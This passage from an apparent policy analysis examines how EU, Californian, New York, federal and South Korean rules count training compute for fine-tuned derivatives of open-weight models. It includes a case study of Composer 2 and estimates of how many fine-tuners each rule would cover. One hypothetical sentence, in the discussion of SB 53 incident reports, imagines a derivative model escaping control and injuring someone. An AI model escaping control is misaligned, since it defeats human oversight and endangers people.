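Both the ratio and the total depend on which operations count as training compute. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives the term two meanings. For an ordinary model, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a systemic-risk model, or one being assessed for that classification, it means the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

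| Activity | Ordinary model | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Training that produced inherited weights | Not stated | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | Apparently does not count | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
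| Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities | Does not count | Does not count |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the cumulative total, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. The compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. The Commission also excludes compute for failed research experiments whose results a developer discards, even if the staff learned something from them.

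The lack of a rule on inherited weights for ordinary models could affect small derivatives. If someone adds 4 × 10^22 FLOP of training to a base model trained with 8 × 10^22, the total of 1.2 × 10^23 is above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, although neither part is above it alone. Counting the earlier training seems the more natural reading, because it updated parameters that are still in the model.

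### Attempts in reinforcement learning

The annex excludes the training of reward models, which score the attempts that a model generates in reinforcement learning, and of value functions, which predict those scores. It does not mention the attempts themselves.

There is a good case for counting the attempts toward the cumulative total. They are private material that a model produces for its own training, much like synthetic data, and the Commission counts synthetic data even when the developer discards it. Low-scoring attempts are usually useful too, because training makes the model less likely to repeat them. But for an ordinary model, the wording suggests that the attempts should not count. Generating text does not change any parameters, and the Commission mentions synthetic data only when explaining the cumulative total. A fine-tuner could reply that the update would be impossible without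 the attempts, but on that reading the word "directly" would exclude very little.

The 6PD formula can show how much is at stake. Say the base developer trained on D_B tokens. The fine-tuner's model generates G tokens of attempts at about two operations per parameter each, and then learns from D_m of those tokens at six operations per parameter each. With the attempts included, the ratio is

m / B = (D_m + G/3) / D_B

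If the fine-tuner trains once on every token generated, including the compute used to generate the attempts raises m by a third. If the model generates three tokens for each one used in training, including that compute doubles m.

In a hypothetical example, a base model that uses 65 billion parameters per token was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so B is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuner's model generates 12 trillion tokens and is trained on 4 trillion of them.

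| Treatment of the attempts | Modification | Share of the base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.56 × 10^24 | 20% | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Counted | 3.12 × 10^24 | 40% | 1.09 × 10^25 |

If the attempts never count, the fine-tuner is not a provider and the model is below 10^25. If they always count, the fine-tuner is the provider of a presumed systemic-risk model. Under the most literal reading of the annex, the model is over the systemic-risk threshold but the fine-tuner is not its provider. The one-third test uses the narrow meaning, because the base is an ordinary model, and gives 20 percent. The check against 10^25 uses the cumulative meaning and gives 1.09 × 10^25. The same gap opened when the Commission dropped the draft's rule for adding base and modification, but here it comes from using two definitions of compute. The Commission could close it with one sentence saying whether attempts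 count in both calculations.

### Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, a programming-tools company now called Grok Build, released a coding model, Composer 2. Users noticed references in it to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

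If a quarter of the compute came from the base, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot did, which is nine times the Commission's cutoff of one third of the base's compute. This calculation doesn't require the number of FLOP. A company stays below the cutoff only if its own training is less than a quarter of the total, and by Robinson's account Cursor's was about three quarters. He may have been counting chip-hours or something other than FLOP, but the discrepancy would have to be very large to put Cursor below the cutoff.

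The type of training also suggests that Cursor controlled the model's weights, even though another company hosted part of the process. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large collection of data, mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with several attempts at each task. Cursor updated all of the model's parameters and, after every training step, sent the new weights to Fireworks AI, whose machines generated the attempts.

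The model's abilities also changed, as the one-third figure is supposed to indicate. The improvement is concentrated in the kind of work Cursor trained for. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on Cursor's internal programming test, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7, hardly better than the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5.

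Cursor could argue that a model specialised in programming is not a general-purpose model. The AI Office's draft guidelines gave that argument some support by listing a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the rules. The Commission left that example out of the final guidelines and added a note that "text" includes code. Composer 2 also started from a general model, so the argument looks weak. If it fails and Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor has at least the ordinary duties for its own training. The open-source exemption would not help, because Cursor has not released Composer 2's weights.

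Whether Composer 2 is also a systemic-risk model is less certain, because that depends on the absolute number of FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The marketing company Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the base, so the 6PD formula gives

B = 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

This figure may be too low, since the token count could refer to an earlier model in the family and leave out later training. The table combines it with Robinson's figure for Composer 2 and a figure for its successor, Composer 2.5, from *Model Drop* in the newsletter handyai (2026). According to the newsletter, 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute was Cursor's own.

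| Model | Base | Cursor's training | Total | Cursor's training divided by the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 5.7 |

On these figures, Composer 2 is about a fifth above the systemic-risk threshold, which is within the 30 percent error that the Commission allows. At that margin, whether reinforcement-learning attempts are counted could decide if the model exceeds the threshold. If Robinson's figure includes these attempts and they took a quarter of Cursor's compute, leaving them out would reduce the total to 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The cumulative definition seems to require counting them, which would keep the total above it. If Moonshot had trained the base on twice as many tokens, every number in the table except the last column would double, and Composer 2 would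 be well over the threshold with or without the attempts.

Composer 2.5 is over the threshold even if the estimate is 30 percent too high, and Cursor's own training would exceed 10^25 without counting the base model. Cursor could still argue to the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. That would be awkward because Cursor described Composer 2's accuracy as competitive with the strongest frontier models. However, that description was about programming tests, and the Commission would look at a wider range of abilities.

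Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. The one-third test will not apply to that model because it will have no base model.

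## What counts under laws in the United States and Asia

On the estimates above, Cursor's models are over the European systemic-risk threshold but well under the American one, which is ten times higher. In the United States, the counting rule matters mainly to developers who start from a base model near or above 10^26 FLOP, or who add a very large amount of training to a smaller one.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

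Executive Order 14110 required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, by the legal research institute LawAI, reproduces the order's definition. Under that definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, or be easy to modify so that it would.

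Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations. The order did not specify whether an earlier developer's operations counted toward that threshold. Someone who fine-tuned a model of that size for a day could argue that their own training fell below the threshold, and an official could reply that the resulting model had taken more than 10^26 operations in total. The phrase about easy modification made the danger of fine-tuning part of the base model's assessment, but it did not settle who should report on a modified version.

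The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have set separate thresholds for training and fine-tuning. A "covered model" would have been one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have met the second threshold if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone whose training met either threshold would have counted as a developer, with all of a developer's duties. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute figures but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

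The bill was meant to treat a fine-tuned copy that fell short of the fine-tuning test as a "covered model derivative", along with unmodified copies, copies modified other than by fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Making a derivative did not make someone a developer. The base model's developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. This duty was central to the dispute over whether the bill would discourage open release.

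The final wording left a gap in this scheme for inexpensive fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price implied by the bill's main threshold, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so the fine-tuning clause, read literally, covered only runs between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. The hospital-software company's day of training would have cost about $1,700, so its model would have been neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative.

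The gap would have widened as computing became cheaper. Once the price fell below about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost less than $10 million, and no fine-tuned copy could have met both conditions.

This was probably a drafting mistake. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) described a version of the bill with no $10 million test, in which every fine-tuned copy was either a new covered model or a derivative. Adding the cost test to the definition of a covered model meant that fewer fine-tuners would count as developers, but repeating it in the definition of a derivative excluded the cheapest modifications from the category designed for them. Base developers would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because their safety protocols had to explain how they tested for the risks of later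 modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

The bill was also unclear about base models trained with just under 10^26 operations. If one company trained a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25, the fine-tuning clause did not apply, because the base was not a covered model. The other clause applied to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but did not specify whether two companies' training should be added together.

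### SB 53's definition of a frontier model

The law that California did enact, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has neither a separate threshold for fine-tuning nor a category of derivatives. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The operation count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

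That sentence applies most clearly to a single company that trains a model in stages. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then continues training it with another 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, although neither run passes the threshold alone. Both runs count even if the developer calls the second one fine-tuning.

The sentence is harder to apply when two companies are involved, because the statute does not define "the developer". It could mean whoever made the latest modification, in which case the total includes the original run no matter who paid for it. It could also mean a single company that did both, in which case the total includes only that company's work. The first, broader reading fits the text better, because the sentence refers to "a preceding foundation model" without limiting who trained it. *California's SB 53*, by the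 Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, also describes the threshold as cumulative compute.

If that is right, California uses cumulative counting to decide which models are frontier models, and the hospital-software company's model is one of them.

### Whose compute makes someone a frontier developer?

SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use," for that model at least enough computing power to meet the specifications in the model definition.

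California's law is most naturally read as counting the compute that this person used. The original developer used nearly all the compute behind the hospital-software company's model, and starting from a better model is not the same as using the compute that trained it. On this reading, California would count compute cumulatively for the model and incrementally for the person.

Shortly before SB 53 passed, Neil Chilson, a technology-policy lawyer, concluded in *More on SB 53* (2025) that companies that fine-tune other people's models had no obligations under the bill. A reader disagreed in a comment, pointing out that the bill's model definition includes the original training run and asking why a fine-tuner's compute total should leave it out.

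The reader's argument has some support in the text. The developer definition refers to the technical specifications of a frontier model, and the counting rule is arguably one of those specifications. A fine-tuner who applied it would include the original run, reach 1.2 × 10^26 and qualify. But this reading makes the words "the person has used" nearly redundant, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy them.

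Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, but that principle is less decisive here because the clause may also be meant to cover a developer who has started a large run but not yet passed 10^26. That purpose would explain the words "intends to use". The clause may also be left over from an earlier draft. Chilson quoted the bill as referring to a person who had trained "a foundation model", while the enacted text uses "a frontier model". If an earlier draft did use the broader term, the clause about computing power set the threshold for developers, and it may have stayed in after the change made part of it unnecessary.

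The law's stated purposes favor the narrower reading. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also instructed the California Department of Technology, in its review of the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, to consider whether the definition applies to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". A company that tunes a downloaded model for a day is not at the frontier in the ordinary sense. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025, likewise described the bill's main targets as companies that "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and have large revenues.

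So a small fine-tuner of a model above 10^26 operations is probably not a frontier developer in California, though this is easy to miss in secondary accounts. For example, a legal summary in the National Law Review defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model and omits the words about the compute that person used. A fine-tuner relying on that summary could easily conclude that the law applied to it.

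The table compares the two readings with SB 1047 and the European one-third test. It shows whether each rule would make the fine-tuner responsible for the modified model, assuming compute costs $1 per 10^18 operations.

| Base (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | SB 1047 | SB 53, own compute only | SB 53, original run included | EU one-third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^21 | No | No | Yes | No |
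| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Probably no | No | Yes | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | Probably no | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Counting the original run makes every fine-tuner in the table responsible, from the ten-person company to one that spends $110 million. Counting only a fine-tuner's own compute exempts the small company, but also everyone else who stays below 10^26 operations. A company could spend $99 million retraining an open-weight model already over the threshold and have no duties as a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have made that company responsible at less than a third of that cost.

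The own-compute reading can also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. In the second and third rows, the combined total is above 10^26, but neither company used that much. Europe has a similar gap for the second row. In the third row, the European test makes the fine-tuner the provider because it did more training than the original developer, while California's law appears to make nobody responsible.

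A company might try to create this situation on purpose by having a parent use 6 × 10^25 operations and a subsidiary add the same amount. SB 53 counts affiliates together when measuring revenue, but its definition of a developer refers only to "the person". In SB 1047, the legislature defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would have made such a split much harder. SB 53 has no equivalent definition. California's attorney general could still argue that the parent started the whole project and intended to use the full amount, particularly if it planned and paid for both runs.

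The Department of Technology could recommend a clearer definition to the legislature but cannot adopt one. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it accepted public comments until June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the legislature replaced that power with the department's yearly recommendations.

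### Substantially modified versions

A new round of training can create new duties for an existing frontier developer without another compute calculation. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

The basic report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, defined as one with revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Either kind of developer can include this information in a longer document, such as the model card that usually accompanies a release.

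The California Legislature did not set a number of operations, or a share of the base model's compute, at which a modification becomes substantial. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide. They can therefore account for changes that use little compute, such as training a model to use new tools or removing its safeguards, but each company can also choose its own test. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so the statute gives them no procedure for deciding whether a modification is substantial.

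Chilson objected that the bill did not make clear whose modifications would trigger reporting duties. If a stranger downloads an open-weight model, changes it substantially and publishes the result, the original developer may never hear of it. Even if it does, the modifier might be anonymous or refuse to provide the information a report requires. Chilson thought the bill appeared to hold the original developer responsible anyway, and proposed adding a sentence stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for that developer.

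The legislature did not add that sentence to the reporting provision. But the objection is weaker than it first appears, because the duty arises when a frontier developer is "deploying" the modified version. Deploying means making a model available to a third party, which includes releasing its weights. The original developer did that with the base model, but the stranger is the one who makes the modified copy available by uploading it. It would make little sense to require a company to report "before, or concurrently with" an upload it doesn't know about.

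Chilson's concern is harder to dismiss for incident reports. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving "one or more of its frontier models" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone else's derivative of an open-weight model escapes control and causes an injury, the statute does not directly settle whether the derivative is still one of the original developer's models. The deadline starts on discovery, though, so the developer would not miss it by failing to learn of the incident.

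One category of incident is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. Ordinary fine-tuning of an open-weight model would probably not qualify, since the licence normally authorises it. Whether fine-tuning that breaches the licence would qualify is less certain, because the statute does not specify whose authorisation matters or whether breaching the licence withdraws it.

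Nobody has to report on the stranger's version if the original developer has no duty to do so and the stranger used too little compute to be a frontier developer. Chilson did not want to fill this gap by regulating fine-tuners. But he expected large companies to customise other firms' models more often than they built their own, and predicted that California would then try to regulate those companies too.

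### New York and Illinois

An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act defined a large developer partly by its own spending. The company had to have trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A small fine-tuner would not have met this definition, even if the model's compute total included every operation since the original run.

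The early bill also covered distillation, the use of a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. This would have closed a loophole in cumulative counting, since a distilled model can gain much of a larger model's ability without using its weights.

In March 2026, New York removed the compute-cost test and the coverage of distilled models and adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. California's definition does not mention distillation. It counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which most naturally means further training of an existing model's weights, not training a new model on another model's answers. On that reading, the compute count for a distilled model would start from zero, as it does under the European guidelines.

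Illinois's SB 315 uses nearly the same definition, so all three states' rules for which models count can be classed as cumulative. None of them sets a separate threshold for modifications, as SB 1047 did, or compares the modification's compute with the base model's, as Europe does.

For the hospital-software company, the definition of a developer matters more. New York chose California's language, which suggests that the company's own compute is too small to meet the definition there, as in California. In any state, a rule that covered everyone who had "trained a frontier model" would be much broader than one that also depended on how much compute that person had used. A short official statement on fine-tuners would be useful before the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

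### The federal bills

Congress has not enacted a counting rule, but one proposal makes small changes to California's wording that could change the result. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same threshold of 10^26. It also counts cumulatively, adding compute from the original training run to compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

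Its definition of a frontier developer covers an entity that has trained or begun to train "a frontier model using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications. It omits California's phrase "the person has used", and the computing power requirement could equally describe the entity's own training, which would exclude a small fine-tuner, or the model, which would include one.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the second reading. It includes the original run and later substantial modifications in the model's total, then defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or initiated training of, "such a model". Under this reading, the hospital-software company could qualify as a frontier developer if a day of fine-tuning counts as training the model. A summary does not override the text of a bill, but courts and officials may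 consult it when the text is ambiguous.

The bill's heaviest duties would still not apply to the company. Only large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. A developer would count as large only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Small fine-tuners would therefore be exempt from the framework and audit even if they count as frontier developers.

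The term "substantial modification" causes a separate problem in the U.S. House of Representatives text. In the definition of a frontier model, it appears at the end of a list of training methods, as though it were another way to add compute. Elsewhere, the text defines it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing a model's weights, enabling customers to fine-tune it and adding a new feature. Releasing weights can greatly increase what other people can do with a model, but it adds no training compute to the total.

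A fine-tuner might argue that the word "other" limits the count to fine-tuning that is itself a substantial modification. Even if that argument succeeded, it would exclude only the fine-tuner's own operations. The base model's 1.2 × 10^26 operations would still count, which would keep the derivative over the threshold.

An official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for substantial modifications. Those criteria could separate minor tuning from changes that need a new risk assessment. The official could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so regulations could exempt more models but could not extend the law to a smaller model that fine-tuning had made dangerous.

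Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and lawmakers have put forward two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, would make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to others.

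These powers would make the choice of counting rule more important than it is in California. If a licensing law treated every derivative of a very large model as a new advanced model, a fine-tuner would need the government's permission to publish even a model that took an afternoon to fine-tune. If the law counted only the fine-tuner's own compute, someone could remove a licensed model's safeguards and release the result without a new application. A liability law would also have to separate harm caused by the base model from harm caused by the modification, and this can't be done with a total number of operations.

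A federal rule might not replace the state ones. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues report. A fine-tuner could then be a frontier developer under federal law but not under California law for the same model.

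### South Korea

South Korea's additional conditions, on the state of the art and on widespread effects, would exclude some derivatives that a 10^26 threshold alone would include. If the original developer's compute counts, the hospital-software company's model passes the threshold immediately. But if the company started from a two-year-old base model, newer models may have surpassed that base, and the fine-tuned model might no longer be state of the art.

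The extra conditions help less when the base model is new. A lightly modified version of one of the best current models is still close to the state of the art and can affect nearly as many people, so it would probably meet all three conditions whenever the base did. The conditions describe the finished system and don't measure how much the fine-tuner contributed. A ten-person company's fine-tuned model could therefore be classified the same way as the base model, on which the original developer spent more than $100 million, and only a separate rule on responsibility would distinguish between the two companies.

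## How many fine-tuners would be covered, and at what cost

Heim and Koessler left fine-tuning out of the count partly because including it would put far more people under regulation. The number depends on how many open-weight base models exceed each threshold and how many people have trained those models further. On current figures, cumulative counting would cover almost no derivative models at 10^26 FLOP, probably hundreds at 10^25, and tens of thousands at 10^23.

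These numbers assume a strict rule, under which anyone who trains a model further is responsible for the resulting model if its cumulative compute exceeds the threshold. The European Commission avoids this with its one-third test, and California probably avoids it by counting only a developer's own compute. But the strict rule is one possible reading of the American definitions, and the most worrying one for small fine-tuners.

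### Open models above each threshold

The research group Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for several hundred open and closed models, in a table that runs to May 2026. In its data notes, Epoch AI calls an estimate "confident" if it expects the true figure to lie within a factor of three, and "likely" if within a factor of ten. The figure for Nemotron comes from an older Epoch AI list of models above 10^25, which used a different confidence scale.

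The last column below shows what it would cost a fine-tuner to use a third of the base model's compute, at $1 per 10^18 operations. SB 1047 implied that price in 2024, and computing is probably cheaper now.

| Open-weight model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Cost of adding a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | $13 million |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Confident | $10 million |
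| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | $7 million |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High precision | $6 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | $3.2 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | Confident | $2.6 million |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.1 × 10^24 | Confident | $2.4 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | $1.9 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | $1.6 million |
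| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | Confident | $770,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 × 10^24 | Likely | $400,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | Confident | $180,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 2.5 × 10^23 | Confident | $83,000 |

The first four, all from 2024, are the only open-weight models with estimates above 10^25. The other nine are a selection from a much larger group between 10^23 and 10^25, which includes most popular base models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) put the number of models above 10^23, including closed ones, at 324 or more.

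No open-weight model in this data has an estimate above 10^26. The hospital-software company's base model, at 1.2 × 10^26, used about three times as much compute as the largest model the company could download from this list. The release of Grok 3's weights could change that. Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would publish them, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026), and Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 3.5 × 10^26. In May, Epoch AI still listed Grok 3 as available only through xAI's servers, but that listing may be out of date, since it listed Grok 2 the same way months after xAI had released the weights.

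Several recent open models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, have no training compute estimate. The larger Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). By the 6PD formula, K3 passes 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens. That is likely, since Moonshot reportedly used about that many for a smaller model. Passing 10^26 FLOP would take more than 160 trillion tokens.

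Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5 is nearly twice the 3.0 × 10^24 used earlier to estimate Composer 2's total. The higher figure raises that total to about 2.3 × 10^25, well over the European systemic-risk threshold whether or not reinforcement-learning attempts count.

### What counts as a derivative

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. The site labels derivative models as fine-tunes, adapters, merges or quantizations. A quantization stores the same weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and it normally involves no training.

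Quantizations can make up most of a count of derivative models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives across five generations. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's model, thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. A law that treated every copy above the threshold as a new model would cover people who had only compressed a file.

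Counts for whole model families are much larger. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* reports that Hugging Face found more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and over 200,000 when it included everything tagged with the name. Neither figure shows how many of these models involved further training.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a narrower definition, covering derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models and leaving out common format conversions and anything with five downloads or fewer. By February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69 percent of new derivatives and Meta's Llama for 11 percent. About three quarters of all downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

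That concentration matters because no open Qwen model with a training compute estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The most popular bases for fine-tuning are small, partly because large models are hard to handle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips.

### An estimate for 10^23

Small models can still pass the lowest threshold, 10^23, because developers now train them on so much text. Epoch's figure for Qwen3 32B implies about 37 trillion training tokens. With that much text, a model needs only 450 million parameters to pass the threshold, and the smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million. Most recent base models pass it, though a few older ones fall short, such as Llama 2 7B at 8.4 × 10^22.

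The next table starts from the Qwen count and narrows it to businesses. The last two steps are assumptions, included to show how much they affect the result.

| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen derivatives | 113,000 | 113,000 | Hugging Face's count |
| Derivatives of all families | 164,000 | 283,000 | Qwen's share is 69% or 40% |
| Involving further training | 45,000 | 283,000 | 5 in 18, as with Granite, or all |
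| With at least 200 downloads | 21,000 | 128,000 | 45%, the share for the whole site |
| Published by a business | 1,000 | 26,000 | Assumed 5% or 20% |
| Distinct businesses | 170 | 13,000 | Assumed six models each, or two |

The 40 percent figure is Lambert and Brand's minimum for Qwen's share of new derivatives since May 2025. Llama led in earlier years, so Qwen's share of the accumulated total is probably closer to 40 than to 69 percent. The proportion of popular models comes from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025). *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had been downloaded at least 200 times and accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. A law could therefore ignore more than half of the models and still cover nearly all of the use.

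Even on the low estimate, a threshold of 10^23 would cover tens of thousands of derivatives, so the worry about numbers is correct at that level. The number of businesses is far less certain and could be anywhere from a few hundred to over ten thousand. Longpre and colleagues attribute 34 percent of recent downloads to unaffiliated individuals and another 24 percent to international or online groups. Companies publish many of the most popular models, so their share of models is probably well below their share of downloads.

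One company may also publish many derivatives. Counterpoint Research notes that DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, four from Qwen and two from Llama, on the output of its R1 model. A regulator would deal with one developer for all six. Some derivatives add no new fine-tuner because they come from the base model's own developer, such as Moonshot's K2.7 Code, which it built on K2.6.

Counts from a public website also leave out private models, such as Composer 2. The hospital-software company might also sell its model without uploading it. Private models are more likely than public ones to belong to businesses, so the low estimate of 170 may be too low.

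### Estimates for 10^25 and 10^26

Four base models have estimated training compute above the 10^25 threshold, and two more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, might exceed it. If each had 146 derivatives, as Granite does, there would be 584 derivatives of the first four models and 876 of all six. If only five in eighteen derivatives involved training, about 160 of the 584 would be trained.

The estimate of 160 to 880 is rough because Granite is only one family, and Laufer and colleagues show others considerably larger. The total would reach a thousand if the six bases averaged about 170 trained derivatives each, which is possible but difficult for models that need several servers to train. One such derivative is Tülu, from the non-profit research institute Ai2. The European Open Source AI Index lists its base as Llama 3.1 405B.

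Few of these derivatives are likely to come from businesses, partly because of the licences. Epoch lists Mistral Large 2 as non-commercial. Grok 2's licence forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Willison reported that a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of Kimi K3 or its derivatives. If businesses made 5 to 20 percent of the 160 to 880 derivatives, they would account for between 8 and about 180 models.

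DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how a small difference in a base model's estimated compute can change the number of fine-tuners covered. Epoch's central estimate puts the model 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, so a fine-tuner could cross it by spending about $300,000. But Epoch labels the estimate only "likely", and the true figure could be anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. If it is slightly higher than the central estimate, every fine-tuned copy is over the threshold, including those that cost $100 to fine-tune.

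The other counting rules leave only a handful of fine-tuners. Here each rule determines whether the fine-tuner is responsible for the modified model.

| Rule | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total exceeds the threshold | 45,000 to 283,000 models | 160 to 880 models | None known |
| Fine-tuner's own compute exceeds the threshold | Composer 2 and 2.5, probably a few others | Composer 2.5, perhaps Composer 2 | None known |
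| Fine-tuner adds over a third of the base, and the total exceeds the threshold | Composer 2 and 2.5, probably a few others | Composer 2 and 2.5 | None known |

If xAI does release Grok 3, a family of fine-tuned models as large as Granite's would add between about 40 and 146 models to the top right cell. The other two cells in that column would probably stay empty, because adding a third to Grok 3's training compute would cost over $100 million.

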